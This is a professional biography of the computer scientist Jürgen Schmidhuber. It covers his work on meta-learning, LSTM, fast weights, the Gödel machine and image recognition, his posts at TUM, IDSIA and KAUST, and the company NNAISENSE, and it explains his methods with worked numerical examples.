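# Jürgen Schmidhuber: a professional biography

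## Studies and first research in Munich and Colorado, 1983 to 1995

Jürgen Schmidhuber (born in Munich in 1963) is a German computer scientist who works on neural networks and on machines that improve their own learning. He is best known for LSTM, or long short-term memory, a neural network design he developed with his student Sepp Hochreiter in the 1990s. Since 1995 he has helped direct IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano. He moved to KAUST, a research university in Saudi Arabia, in 2021 and received an appointment at the company Sakana AI in September 2026. Two short biographies, CERN's *Schmidhuber, Jürgen* and USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, state in almost the same words that his aim in life since the age of about 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. He presumably wrote the sentence himself, decades later. He also wrote most histories of his early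 research, so the papers he wrote at the time are important sources.

### Neural networks and learning to learn

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes on a result. Each connection has a weight that multiplies the signal travelling along it, so the weights determine what the network does.

Training means finding good weights. The usual method, gradient descent, is to measure the error on an example, work out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and move it a little that way. For example, a very simple network might have one weight w and turn an input x into the output wx. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, then the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so w should go up. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by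 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Real networks do this for thousands or billions of weights at once, using backpropagation to compute the slopes.

A recurrent neural network feeds its own earlier activity back in, so it can process sequences such as speech or text. That makes it powerful and hard to train. To connect a cue with an event twenty steps later, backpropagation has to carry an error signal back through twenty rounds of computation. In the 1980s, Schmidhuber (2019) recalls in *Deep Learning*, a history of his own early work, gradient methods coped with shallow networks and failed on deep ones, most obviously on recurrent ones. (Hochreiter explained why in a 1991 diploma thesis that led to LSTM.)

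In all of this, gradient descent stays as a person wrote it, however long the network trains. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, a system tries to improve its method of learning as well as its performance on a task. Many researchers use the term loosely, but Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, excludes both the reuse of old training on a new task and the tuning of a few settings. He requires the learning algorithm to be written in a language that can express any program and to be able to rewrite itself in any computable way, inside a framework that keeps only the useful changes. He also calls this recursive self-improvement.

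### Degrees and posts

Schmidhuber studied computer science and mathematics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) from 1983 to 1987, according to his KAUST profile. He earned a diploma, then the standard German degree and roughly equivalent to a master's. From 1988 to 1991 he worked on his doctorate there under the computer scientist Wilfried Brauer and the biophysicist Klaus Schulten. His dissertation's English title is "Dynamic Neural Nets and the Fundamental Spatio-Temporal Credit Assignment Problem". Credit assignment means working out which connection, at which earlier moment, was responsible for a later result.

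According to Schmidhuber, the dissertation collected work he had done since 1989, including networks that learn where to look in an image, networks that propose subgoals, and networks that adjust other networks. He had published some of this work before receiving the degree. In a paper for a 1990 summer school, Schmidhuber (1990) surveyed his algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system gets rewards and penalties but no correct answers.

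After his doctorate, Schmidhuber spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Colorado, as TUM reported in 2004 when it appointed him to a professorship. His papers confirm the stay. One gives the address of the computer science department at the University of Colorado at Boulder and acknowledges grants held by Michael C. Mozer, a researcher on recurrent networks, so Mozer was very probably his host. Another is a Boulder technical report of November 1992.

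In August 1993 he completed his Habilitation, a German qualification above the doctorate, at TUM. Candidates earn it with a second large body of research, and it gives them the right to teach independently as a *Privatdozent*. Traditionally, it was required to become a full professor. Schmidhuber's Habilitation thesis dealt in part with a network that modifies its own weights, an idea that goes back to his diploma thesis.

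### The 1987 diploma thesis

The thesis is titled *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, with the subtitle "on learning how to learn: the meta-meta-... hook". Schmidhuber dated it 14 May 1987. It is 62 pages long, and mediaTUM, the university's online library, lists it as a diploma thesis in English.

Its starting point is that no small set of algorithms can capture what learning is. People use too many strategies, each suited to some context, for a programmer to write them all down, so a machine should learn its strategies too. Every problem then becomes at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. Schmidhuber applied the same reasoning to the strategies for improving strategies, and saw no reason to limit the number of levels.

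One way to build such a machine starts from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs roughly as a breeder improves animals: make many variants, test them, keep the best, vary those again. Schmidhuber published a paper on the technique with colleagues in the same year and believed it was the first. It wasn't. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, Nichael Cramer had published the idea in 1985 and Stephen F. Smith had proposed something related in 1980. He still claims priority for programs with loops and of variable length. (He concedes another case from this period outright: a faster way of computing gradients for recurrent networks, which he published in 1991 and which Ron Williams had derived before him.)

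The thesis applied genetic programming to itself, under the name Meta-Evolution. A small invented example with three levels shows how this can work.

The task programs must sort short lists of numbers. The best one so far sorts four of the ten test lists correctly.

Evolvers are programs that take task programs and produce new ones. Evolver A changes one instruction at random. Evolver B copies a block of instructions from one good program into another. Each produces 100 new task programs from the same starting stock. A's best program sorts five lists, a gain of one, and B's best sorts eight, a gain of four, so B survives.

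*Meta-evolvers* take evolvers and produce new ones. Meta-evolver M changes one line of B at random, while N splices B together with another evolver. Each produces 20 new evolvers, which go through the same trial as A and B. The best evolver from M gains four lists, no better than B. The best from N gains six, so all ten lists come out right. N survives, and a further level could now produce alternatives to it.

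The number of runs grows quickly with each level. Testing one evolver takes 100 programs × 10 lists = 1,000 runs. Testing one meta-evolver takes 20 times that, or 20,000, and if the next level up also needs 20 trials per candidate, each candidate there takes 400,000. Also, however many levels there are, somebody has to write the top one by hand, and there is no higher level to improve it.

Self-reference is a way around that difficulty. The thesis abstract calls for applying some initial strategies to themselves, which requires a system that can inspect and change all of its own relevant parts, plus some evolutionary pressure to keep the changes sensible. Schmidhuber's proposal was called Prototypical Self-Referential Associating Learning Mechanisms (PSALMs). He later wrote in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that it combined self-reference with the "reinforcement learning economies" of John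 Holland, a pioneer of genetic algorithms. In Holland's scheme, a program consists of many rules that hold a kind of money. To act, a rule pays the rules that acted just before it and made its action possible, while outside reward goes to the rules active when it arrives. Rules that belong to useful chains accumulate money, and the others run out. Once some rules can alter other rules or themselves, the same payments can be used to evaluate changes to the learning method as well as ordinary actions.

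In the abstract, Schmidhuber reports implementing only the self-referential mechanisms, and he mentions no experiments with Meta-Evolution. He describes a simple language that could refer to itself and extend itself, and "a few empirical results" from putting it under pressure to organise. He acknowledged that these results did not show any concrete case of self-reference, and that his computers were clearly too weak to make one likely in a reasonable time. The work, he wrote, "tends to having inspiring character rather than presenting a practical guidance".

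His later descriptions are much bolder. In slides, Schmidhuber (2017) calls the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" and contrasts it with the informal remarks of I. J. Good. Good, a British statistician, had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could design a better one, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, says that Good had no algorithm and that the thesis made aspects of his idea concrete.

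Good began with a machine that already surpassed its designers and asked what would follow, whereas Schmidhuber began with a feeble system and asked what mechanism could get it started. But describing a mechanism is far from producing an intelligence explosion, and the 1987 results give no evidence on whether the improvements would continue. EURISKO, a program by the American researcher Douglas Lenat, was a partial but working precedent, with rules of thumb that could modify other rules of thumb. The abstract names it as a source of ideas. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes Lenat's system as human-assisted, and Schmidhuber wanted to add improvement without human help.

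Sources other than Schmidhuber support at least the date. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, dates the first appearance of meta-learning in the literature to 1987 and cites his thesis. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also credits the thesis with applying evolutionary search to learning procedures as well as solutions.

### Artificial curiosity

By 1990 Schmidhuber had turned to neural networks trained by gradient descent. One question was how a learning system should behave when nobody tells it what to do. In his design of that year, a network called the controller produces actions, or more generally patterns, and a network called the world model predicts their results. The world model learns to minimize its prediction error, while the controller learns to maximize that same error. The controller therefore keeps looking for situations that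 the model cannot yet predict, and the model keeps learning to predict them.

The design has a flaw, which Schmidhuber identified the following year. Put the system in front of a television showing white noise. The noise is unpredictable for ever, the error stays high for ever, and the controller never has a reason to look away. His 1991 version therefore rewards the controller for the *improvement* in the model's predictions:

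reward = error before learning − error after learning

If the error on the noise is 0.5 both before and after a round of training, the 1990 rule gives a reward of 0.5 and the 1991 rule gives none. If the system looks at a moving ball instead, and the error drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the 1991 rule gives a reward of 0.2. A blank wall, with no error before or after, brings no reward under either rule, so the 1991 rule treats what can't be learned the same as what is already known.

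The 1990 report also has a section on meta-learning, which Schmidhuber quotes in his 2020 history. A world model could predict the controller's future outputs as well as its inputs. A perfect model of that kind would have to represent how training changes the controller, and this, he wrote, "comes close to the notion of learning how to learn". The remark was speculative, and no such model existed. He later connected artificial curiosity with image-generating systems developed much later, a claim that is part of his disputes over credit.

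### The history compressor

In the second project, Schmidhuber tried to make long sequences easier to learn from by shortening them first. A recurrent network learns to predict its next input. Correctly predicted inputs carry no new information, so the network passes only the inputs it fails to predict, along with when they occurred, to a second network that does the same on a slower time scale. When a network stops improving, its weights are frozen and another network is added above it. No information is lost, because the original sequence can be reconstructed from the predictor and the timed record of inputs it failed to predict.

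For example, each sequence might have 22 letters. The first is either P or Q, the next twenty are the same in every sequence, and the last repeats the first. The bottom network soon learns to predict the twenty fixed letters but can't predict the first or the last, so it passes only those two to the network above. This removes the twenty-step gap between them, and the higher network easily learns that P is followed by P and Q by Q.

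In *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, the Boulder paper supported by the Mozer grants, Schmidhuber also describes a method that replaces the stack with two recurrent networks. An "automatizer" receives every input, and a "chunker" receives only the inputs that the automatizer failed to predict. The automatizer must also predict the chunker's internal state, which requires it to form, early in the sequence, the same useful memories that the chunker formed easily. As the automatizer improves, fewer inputs reach the chunker, and ideally the chunker is no longer needed.

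Hochreiter ran the experiments. On prediction tasks with a gap of 20 steps between the relevant events, conventional recurrent training showed no improvement after more than a million training sequences. The two-network system needed fewer than 5,000 in most runs, even though it sent errors back through only three earlier steps. A stack of predictors also learned to distinguish strings of a's and b's with long identical endings, which the conventional algorithm could not do, though the stack needed a few hundred thousand sequences. The differences were large, but the researchers had built the tasks to contain long gaps and plenty of predictable material, the conditions in which the method should work best. The method could not compress white noise at all. Schmidhuber also warned that he had no proof that the two-network version was stable, since the automatizer's additional task could make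 it unlearn good predictions. By 1993, according to his own history, the approach had handled a task more than 1,000 computational stages deep.

### Fast weights

In an ordinary neural network, the weights change slowly during training, while the activity of the units changes quickly. Anything the network has to remember for a few moments must therefore be stored in the activity. A network with 100 hidden units can store only 100 numbers this way, but it may have 10,000 weights on the connections between those units. Christoph von der Malsburg, a German neuroscientist, proposed in 1981 that weights might change quickly too. Schmidhuber extended this idea in a Munich report of March 1991 with a network that learns by gradient descent how to change the weights.

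*Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, the 1992 journal version, describes two networks without recurrent connections. A slow network receives the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network. The fast network's weights serve as the memory. Because the system is differentiable, an error at the fast network's output can be propagated back through its weights to the slow network, which learns what to store. The paper illustrates the method with two experiments with delays of unknown length.

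The best-known form of the update is short enough to work by hand. In today's notation the slow network produces two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and the fast weights W change by

W ← W + v kᵀ

Here v kᵀ is the outer product, a table of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. Reading the memory means multiplying W by a query q, which gives W q.

Start with a two-by-two W full of zeros. Store the value v = (2, 3) under the key k = (1, 0). The outer product has the rows (2, 0) and (3, 0), and W is now equal to it. Next store v = (5, 1) under k = (0, 1). This adds the rows (0, 5) and (0, 1), so that W has the rows (2, 5) and (3, 1). The query q = (1, 0) gives

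(2×1 + 5×0, 3×1 + 1×0) = (2, 3),

which is the first value, intact. The query (0, 1) gives (5, 1), the second.

The rule's weakness is that it only adds. Storing (1, 1) under the key (1, 0), which is already in use, makes the same query return (3, 4), the sum of the old and new values. Keys that partly overlap also mix their values, so the slow network has to learn to choose keys with little overlap for values it needs to keep separate.

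Schmidhuber's accounts differ slightly on when he introduced the outer product. The 2020 history presents it as a simplification he made in 1993, while the current version of *Deep Learning* also cites the 1992 article for it. The date matters somewhat in the later argument over whether this work anticipated the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

In Colorado he merged the two networks into one, returning to the question of his diploma thesis. The technical report of November 1992 describes a recurrent network that receives its own errors as input and has special outputs that can select any of its connections and read and change that connection's weight. The number of these outputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of connections, so twenty binary outputs are enough to address a million. Gradient descent sets the network's initial weights, and the network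 can then change them by a procedure of its own. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, a 1993 paper that again has a Munich address, Schmidhuber argues that a network can "in principle" escape the limits of learning rules fixed by hand, and he constructs one to support the claim.

Writers sometimes confuse this network with the proposal in the thesis. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* describes the 1987 proposal as training neural networks that take in their own weights and predict updates for them. That description fits the 1993 matrix fairly well, but no such network appears in the thesis abstract. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* more accurately treats the two as separate steps, six years apart.

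## Directing IDSIA in Lugano from 1995

According to his KAUST profile, Schmidhuber became scientific director of IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, in March 1995. Most of the work that made him well known comes from his years there, and his students and postdocs led much of it.

### The institute and his posts

Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian entrepreneur and philanthropist, founded IDSIA in 1988 according to USI, or in 1987 according to the Dalle Molle Foundation's *Angello Dalle Molle*. He wanted research free of university bureaucracy and funded it through his foundation, with considerable public money as well. Mauro Martinoni, a former education official of the canton of Ticino, recalled for the institute's 35th anniversary that when he visited in 1993, "the idea was to close it down" (USI, 2023). Two men he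 met there, Luca Maria Gambardella and Carlo Lepori, gave him hope for it. A few years later IDSIA became affiliated with USI, the region's university, and SUPSI, its university of applied sciences.

The foundation no longer supports the institute. USI (2021) reported that the canton funds it through the two universities, and that its researchers compete for Swiss and European grants and work with companies. The institute had about 80 researchers in 2021, and USI counted 130 staff in 2023.

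Schmidhuber's title varies between sources. A profile from about 2016 by ALaRI, an institute at USI, lists him as director since 1995. KAUST's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* also lists him as director from 1995, for the period before he moved to Saudi Arabia, but elsewhere on the page as scientific director from the same year. USI names Lepori, Gambardella and Schmidhuber as former directors, and says Gambardella led the institute for 25 years, until Andrea Rizzoli took over in December 2020. Gambardella and Schmidhuber therefore probably shared the leadership from 1995, with Schmidhuber on the scientific side. SUPSI lists Cesare Alippi, Marco Zaffalon and Schmidhuber as the three scientific directors under Rizzoli, the current director. DLD's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a speaker page for a June 2026 conference, still lists him as scientific director.

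He held several professorships alongside this post. According to ALaRI, he became a professor at SUPSI in 2003. In 2004 he also became head of cognitive robotics at TU Munich, as *Professor Extraordinarius*, a rank below full professor. ALaRI says he held that rank until April 2009, while the World Science Festival says until 2008. ALaRI's date is probably more accurate, since it is more specific and fits with his becoming a full professor at USI in 2009. He held that chair until 2021 and has been an adjunct professor there since.

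### The vanishing training signal

LSTM began in Munich with Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis, which Schmidhuber supervised. Hochreiter wanted to know why recurrent networks failed to learn connections between events far apart in time.

Each step that backpropagation takes back in time multiplies the error signal by some factor. For a single unit connected to itself, the factor is the weight of that connection times the slope of the unit's response (how much its output changes when its input changes a little). With a weight of 1.8 and a slope of 0.5, the factor is 0.9. One step back, 90% of the signal is left. After 100 steps there is

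0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003.

An input from 100 steps ago therefore has almost no influence on what the network learns, however important it was. With a weight of 2.2, the factor becomes 1.1, so after 100 steps the signal is nearly 14,000 times as large and the weights change wildly. Hochreiter showed that signals in typical deep or recurrent networks either shrink or grow in this way. Schmidhuber calls the thesis one of the most important documents in the history of machine learning and says it also contained the basic principles of the solution.

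### LSTM

The signal keeps its strength if the factor is exactly 1. This is hard to arrange in an ordinary unit because the slope changes with the unit's activity. LSTM therefore has *memory cells*, which add new values to what they already hold. A cell's connection to itself has a fixed weight of 1, and no squashing function changes the value along it, so the slope is also 1. Over 100 steps, the signal along this path is multiplied by 1¹⁰⁰ = 1.

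A cell like this would also add up every irrelevant input it received. Gates prevent that. A gate is a small trained unit that looks at the current input and the network's recent output and produces a number between 0 and 1. The input gate multiplies whatever is about to enter the cell, and the output gate multiplies what the rest of the network can read from it:

new content = old content + input gate × candidate value

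In the 22-letter sequences from the history compressor, the last letter repeats the first and the twenty in between never change. If the network codes P as +1 and Q as −1, and the first letter is P, the input gate is 1 at that letter and the cell goes from 0 to 1. For the next twenty letters the input gate is 0, so the cell stays at 1. Before the last letter the output gate opens, and the network reads the 1 and predicts P. Gradient descent can train the gates along with the rest of the network because the error at the last letter reaches the first one undiminished.

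Hochreiter and Schmidhuber named the design in a 1995 technical report. It failed its first peer review that year, and the main paper, with Hochreiter as first author, appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* in 1997.

This version had trouble with streams that never stop. If a second sequence follows the first without a reset and begins with Q, the cell goes from 1 to 0 and the network can't tell what it saw. If it begins with P, the cell goes to 2, then perhaps 3. Felix Gers, one of Schmidhuber's later students, solved this at IDSIA in 1999 and 2000, with Schmidhuber and the postdoc Fred Cummins, by adding a forget gate:

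new content = forget gate × old content + input gate × candidate value

A forget gate of 0 at the start of each sequence clears the cell, and a gate of 1 preserves its contents. The training signal now shrinks whenever the gate is below 1, and 100 steps at 0.9 reduce it to about 0.00003 of its original size, the same figure as before. But the network can learn when to keep or discard a memory, and LSTM with forget gates became the standard version.

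### Speech, handwriting and commercial use

Speech and handwriting were also difficult to label for training. A recording of the word "cat" may have 100 short slices of sound but only three letters, and marking which slices belong to which letter is slow. In 2006 Alex Graves, another of Schmidhuber's students, and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that makes this marking unnecessary.

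At each slice, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. To turn a sequence of these outputs into text, CTC merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. Many different sequences give the same text, and the method adds up their probabilities. Suppose there are two slices and the right answer is the single letter "a". The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 at the first slice and 0.5 at the second, and gives the rest to the blank. Three sequences produce the right answer:

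- "a", "a": 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- "a", blank: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- blank, "a": 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The total is 0.80, and training pushes it up without anyone having to decide where the "a" really was.

Graves had already led the group's first successful use of LSTM on speech in 2004. Through his work, LSTM trained with CTC won three international competitions in connected handwriting recognition in 2009, for French, Farsi and Arabic.

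In the following decade, engineers at large companies built products around LSTM, a design from his group. Google used it with CTC for speech recognition on Android phones in 2015. By 2017 both Google and Facebook were translating text with pairs of LSTMs, one to process the original and one to produce the translation. In his own history, Schmidhuber also lists Apple's QuickType keyboard, on roughly a billion iPhones, and the voice of Amazon's Alexa, and he puts Facebook's output at over 30 billion translations a week.

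Transformers have since replaced LSTM in most language systems. An LSTM must process a text in order because each step needs the previous step's result, whereas a Transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once. This suits modern chips and makes it practical to train on far more text. The change was gradual. According to Schmidhuber, Google's speech recognition that ran directly on phones still used LSTM in 2019.

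The idea behind the memory cell also spread to networks that aren't recurrent. A signal passing back through 100 layers shrinks for the same reason as one passing back through 100 time steps. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published the Highway Network, in which a layer with input x computes

g(x) × x + t(x) × h(x).

Here h(x) is the layer's ordinary output, and g and t are gates. When g is near 1, the input passes forward almost unchanged, and so does the training signal on its way back. Earlier networks of this kind had at most a few tens of layers, while this one worked with more than a hundred. ResNet, a design published by other researchers that December, computes x + h(x), the same formula with both gates fixed at 1. ResNet became far better known and is now one of the cases in Schmidhuber's arguments over credit.

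### Image recognition, 2011 and 2012

Dan Cireşan, a Romanian postdoc, led IDSIA's work on images. He used *convolutional* networks, in which a small filter slides across the picture to detect the same pattern anywhere, and further layers combine the patterns into larger ones. Pooling layers in between shrink the result, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two square. Kunihiko Fukushima had already published the basic architecture in Japan in 1979, and others, including Yann LeCun, had developed it since.

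IDSIA made convolutional networks faster to train. These networks require thousands of simple calculations, which graphics processors can do in parallel. Others had already run them on graphics processors, but with programs rigidly tailored to the hardware. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues presented a flexible program that ran 10 to 60 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one. For a very large network, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. A training run of 20 passes would therefore take about half a day instead of a month, so the researchers could try many designs.

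They could also train deep networks with plain backpropagation. Many researchers at the time believed that deep networks first needed unsupervised training, in which the network learns from unlabelled data. Schmidhuber's own history compressor had worked that way. Cireşan's results showed that unsupervised training wasn't necessary with enough labelled images and computing power.

The best-known test came in August 2011, at a contest in California organised by researchers from Bochum and Copenhagen. Entrants had to sort 12,630 photographs of German traffic signs into 43 types. IDSIA entered a committee of 25 networks, trained on the original images and on versions with adjusted contrast, and averaged their answers. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, the organisers' own account, give these results:

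| Entrant | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | 99.46% | 0.54% |
| Best individual person | 99.22% | 0.78% |
| Average person | 98.84% | 1.16% |
| Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun | 98.31% | 1.69% |
| Random forests (team CAOR) | 96.14% | 3.86% |

In *2011*, a post on his website, Schmidhuber (2021) gives the machine's error rate as 0.56%, a trivial difference. He also writes that the machine did twice as well as the human test subjects, which is right for the average person. But the best person made only about 1.4 times as many errors as the machine and beat every other program in the contest.

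The human figures also need some care. The average comes from 32 people who each classified about 400 images, so some may have had harder images than others. For a fairer comparison, the organisers tried out eight people on 500 images and had the best of them do the entire test. The machine's lead over this person was statistically significant, but all the participants looked at small cropped pictures and clicked one of 43 buttons, which is very different from reading signs on the road. People mostly confused speed limits at low resolution, while more than 15% of the machine's errors came from a single diamond-shaped sign in overexposed photographs, a shape that people generally find easy. The result was a first for a narrow task, but it didn't show that machines could see as well as people. A later network has since broken the record with 99.71%, according to INI's *Results*, the contest's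 official table.

Cireşan's networks also won contests in recognizing Chinese handwriting in May 2011, outlining nerve cells in microscope images in the spring of 2012, and finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue that September. According to *Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation vs. Classification in Computational Pathology*, a later paper on the same task, the cancer contest used only five slides, and Cireşan's method had an F-score of 0.782, where 1 means finding every dividing cell with no false alarms. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber counted eight contest wins for his team since 2009, including the handwriting prizes.

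Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reported that the method also worked well outside the contests. On handwritten digits, a committee of 35 networks had an error rate of 0.23%, against roughly 0.2% for people. On photographs of ten kinds of object, such as birds and planes, the method cut the lowest error rate from 18.5% to 11.2%. Later in 2012 AlexNet, a similar network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, won ImageNet, a contest with a much larger set of photographs. AlexNet got most of the credit, which Schmidhuber has disputed ever since.

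### The Gödel machine

In these years Schmidhuber also returned to the subject of his diploma thesis, programs that rewrite themselves. The thesis had relied on evolutionary pressure to keep the changes sensible. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) required a mathematical proof instead. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

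The machine starts with one program that interacts with its environment, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function, which defines success. It looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any part of the old, including the searcher.

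Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left to live and earns one point per task. At 10 steps per task it will earn 100,000 points. A rewrite would take 1,000 steps and cut each task to 8 steps, which gives

(1,000,000 − 1,000) / 8 = 124,875 points.

The proof is harder than it looks. A machine that leaves its code alone also keeps searching and might soon find something better, so 100,000 is too low a figure for the alternative. The proof must therefore show that switching now is also better than waiting. This requirement allowed Schmidhuber to prove that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available to it, given its axioms and its initial searcher. It also removes the tower of levels from the 1987 thesis, because a proof about all future success already covers how a change affects later changes.

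The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the axioms. To prove that a change will help a robot in a kitchen, the machine needs a formal description of kitchens that is accurate enough to reason from. People who improve learning programs rarely have one. They try a change, measure the result and keep it if it seems to work. A Gödel machine can't act on such results unless its axioms allow it to derive a proof from them. Gödel's theorem also imposes a theoretical limit. Some true statements can't be proved within a given set of axioms, so the machine can't make any improvement that depends on proving one.

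Time is another obstacle. Schmidhuber's searcher tries every proof-writing program and gives short ones a larger share of the time. If the language has 50 instructions and the shortest program that does the job is 20 instructions long, its share is 1 in 50²⁰, and the search takes around 10³⁴ times as long as running that one program. The theory treats this factor as a constant because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, so the search still has an optimal order of complexity, but no real computer could finish it in a reasonable time. The machine might rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

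Schmidhuber acknowledged that a realistic machine cannot benefit from improvements whose usefulness it can't prove within its limits of time and memory. He expected some useful proofs to be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a negligible delay. The paper presents a theoretical design that had not been implemented.

### Students and colleagues

Schmidhuber considered Marcus Hutter's work the most closely related to the Gödel machine. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* describes Hutter, a German researcher, as Schmidhuber's former postdoc. Hutter is best known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run it because it needs unlimited computing power, but it gave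 researchers an exact definition of general intelligence to debate.

Hutter supervised the doctorate of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014, for $500 million according to USI. According to a 2016 speaker biography published by ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, DeepMind's first PhDs in machine learning and AI came from Schmidhuber's lab. Schmidhuber probably supplied that text himself, though Legg's case supports the claim. Graves also later worked at DeepMind.

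Others went into universities. Hochreiter, who had been Schmidhuber's student in Munich rather than Lugano, now heads the machine learning institute at Johannes Kepler University in Linz. Neurotree's *Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ph.D*, an incomplete academic family tree, also lists Julian Togelius, who became a leading researcher on AI in games, and Tobias Glasmachers, a postdoc from 2009 to 2011. Jonathan Masci, the doctoral student on Cireşan's team, co-founded the company NNAISENSE with Schmidhuber in 2014.

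## NNAISENSE, KAUST and Sakana AI, 2014 to 2026

In September 2014, shortly before Google and others began building products on LSTM, Schmidhuber co-founded the company NNAISENSE (pronounced "nascence") in Lugano. The month comes from startup.ch, a directory of Swiss start-ups. Startupticker reported that his co-founders, Faustino Gomez, Jan Koutník, Jonathan Masci and Bas Steunebrink, had all been researchers at IDSIA. Gomez became chief executive and Schmidhuber president, and Hochreiter served as an adviser.

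### One network for many customers

The founders wanted to build general-purpose AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one system that can learn many kinds of work. They planned to develop it through paid work for companies in different industries, with each problem adding to what the system could do. "I think it will only take a small team like ours," Schmidhuber said in *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*, a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek profile. NNAISENSE then had 25 employees, many of them his former students, and he said that paying them private-sector rates kept them from leaving Lugano for companies such as DeepMind.

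A network that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two weights that both start at 1, and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On task A, the correct output for the inputs (1, 1) is 2, which the network already gives. On task B, the correct output for the inputs (1, 0) is 3, but the network gives 1. Only w₁ affects the output on task B, so training on B raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network's output on task A is then 4. The weights 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone never reaches them.

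In a 2018 IDSIA technical report, *One Big Net For Everything*, Schmidhuber proposed a way around this. A copy of the network learns the new skill, using whatever old skills help. The main network then trains on records of the copy performing the new skill, mixed with records of earlier versions performing the skills worth keeping. In the example, the main network would practise A and B together and could reach 3 and −1. Schmidhuber compared this to his 1991 history compressor, in which one network gradually took over what another had learned. He expected similar tasks to come to share parts of the network, so that each new one would be quicker to learn than the last.

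The report describes how a company might turn a series of contracts into one increasingly capable system, but NNAISENSE's customers bought systems that were each built for a particular machine or process.

### Parking, running and factory work

NNAISENSE taught a model car to park in a project for Audi. The company used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network entirely in simulation, with raw camera data as its only input. The engineers then moved the network into the real model car, where it controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes and could reach the parking spot from any starting position. They showed this on stage in December 2016 at NIPS, the leading conference on neural networks. Alma Mundi Ventures, a Spanish venture capital firm that invested in NNAISENSE, stated in a PR Newswire press release that nobody had parked a vehicle with reinforcement learning before. The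 demonstration dealt with a real difficulty in robotics, moving a controller from a simulator to a physical machine, though parking a miniature car on a stage is much easier than parking on a street.

The same release mentions a large steel producer that was testing NNAISENSE's networks for finding defects and classifying materials. In 2019 the company showed a robotic hand, made with the German automation firm Festo, that learned to manipulate objects. In 2022 it released a software library for evolutionary algorithms. Schmidhuber told Bloomberg Businessweek about a powerful medical technology but would not describe it or name the customer, so there is no way to judge it.

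NNAISENSE's best-documented success was winning the "Learning to Run" contest at NIPS in 2017, in which entrants competed to make a simulated human body run through an obstacle course as fast as possible. The company beat 441 other contestants and won a computer worth $70,000. Its runner reached 4.6 metres per second, about 10% faster than the 4.2 reached by a team from China. The win showed that a small company could compete in reinforcement learning, though on one simulated task.

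### Investors and a change of emphasis

Alma Mundi made the first large investment in NNAISENSE in January 2017. It usually put between $500,000 and $5 million into a company, and Bloomberg Businessweek later described this investment as "a few million dollars". The glass maker Schott invested in November 2018 and took a seat on the board. Schott wanted to automate more of its glass production, according to Printed Electronics Now's *SCHOTT Invests in AI Start Up NNAISENSE* (2018).

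Schott had a leading role in this second round when it joined, but Samsung Ventures was the lead investor by the close, according to Capital Riesgo. The other backers included the venture arm of the energy company Repsol, Alma Mundi again, and Metaplanet, the investment company of Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn. The investors did not disclose the amounts. Owler's *Nnaisense Funding History*, a weak source, dates the last investment to December 2019.

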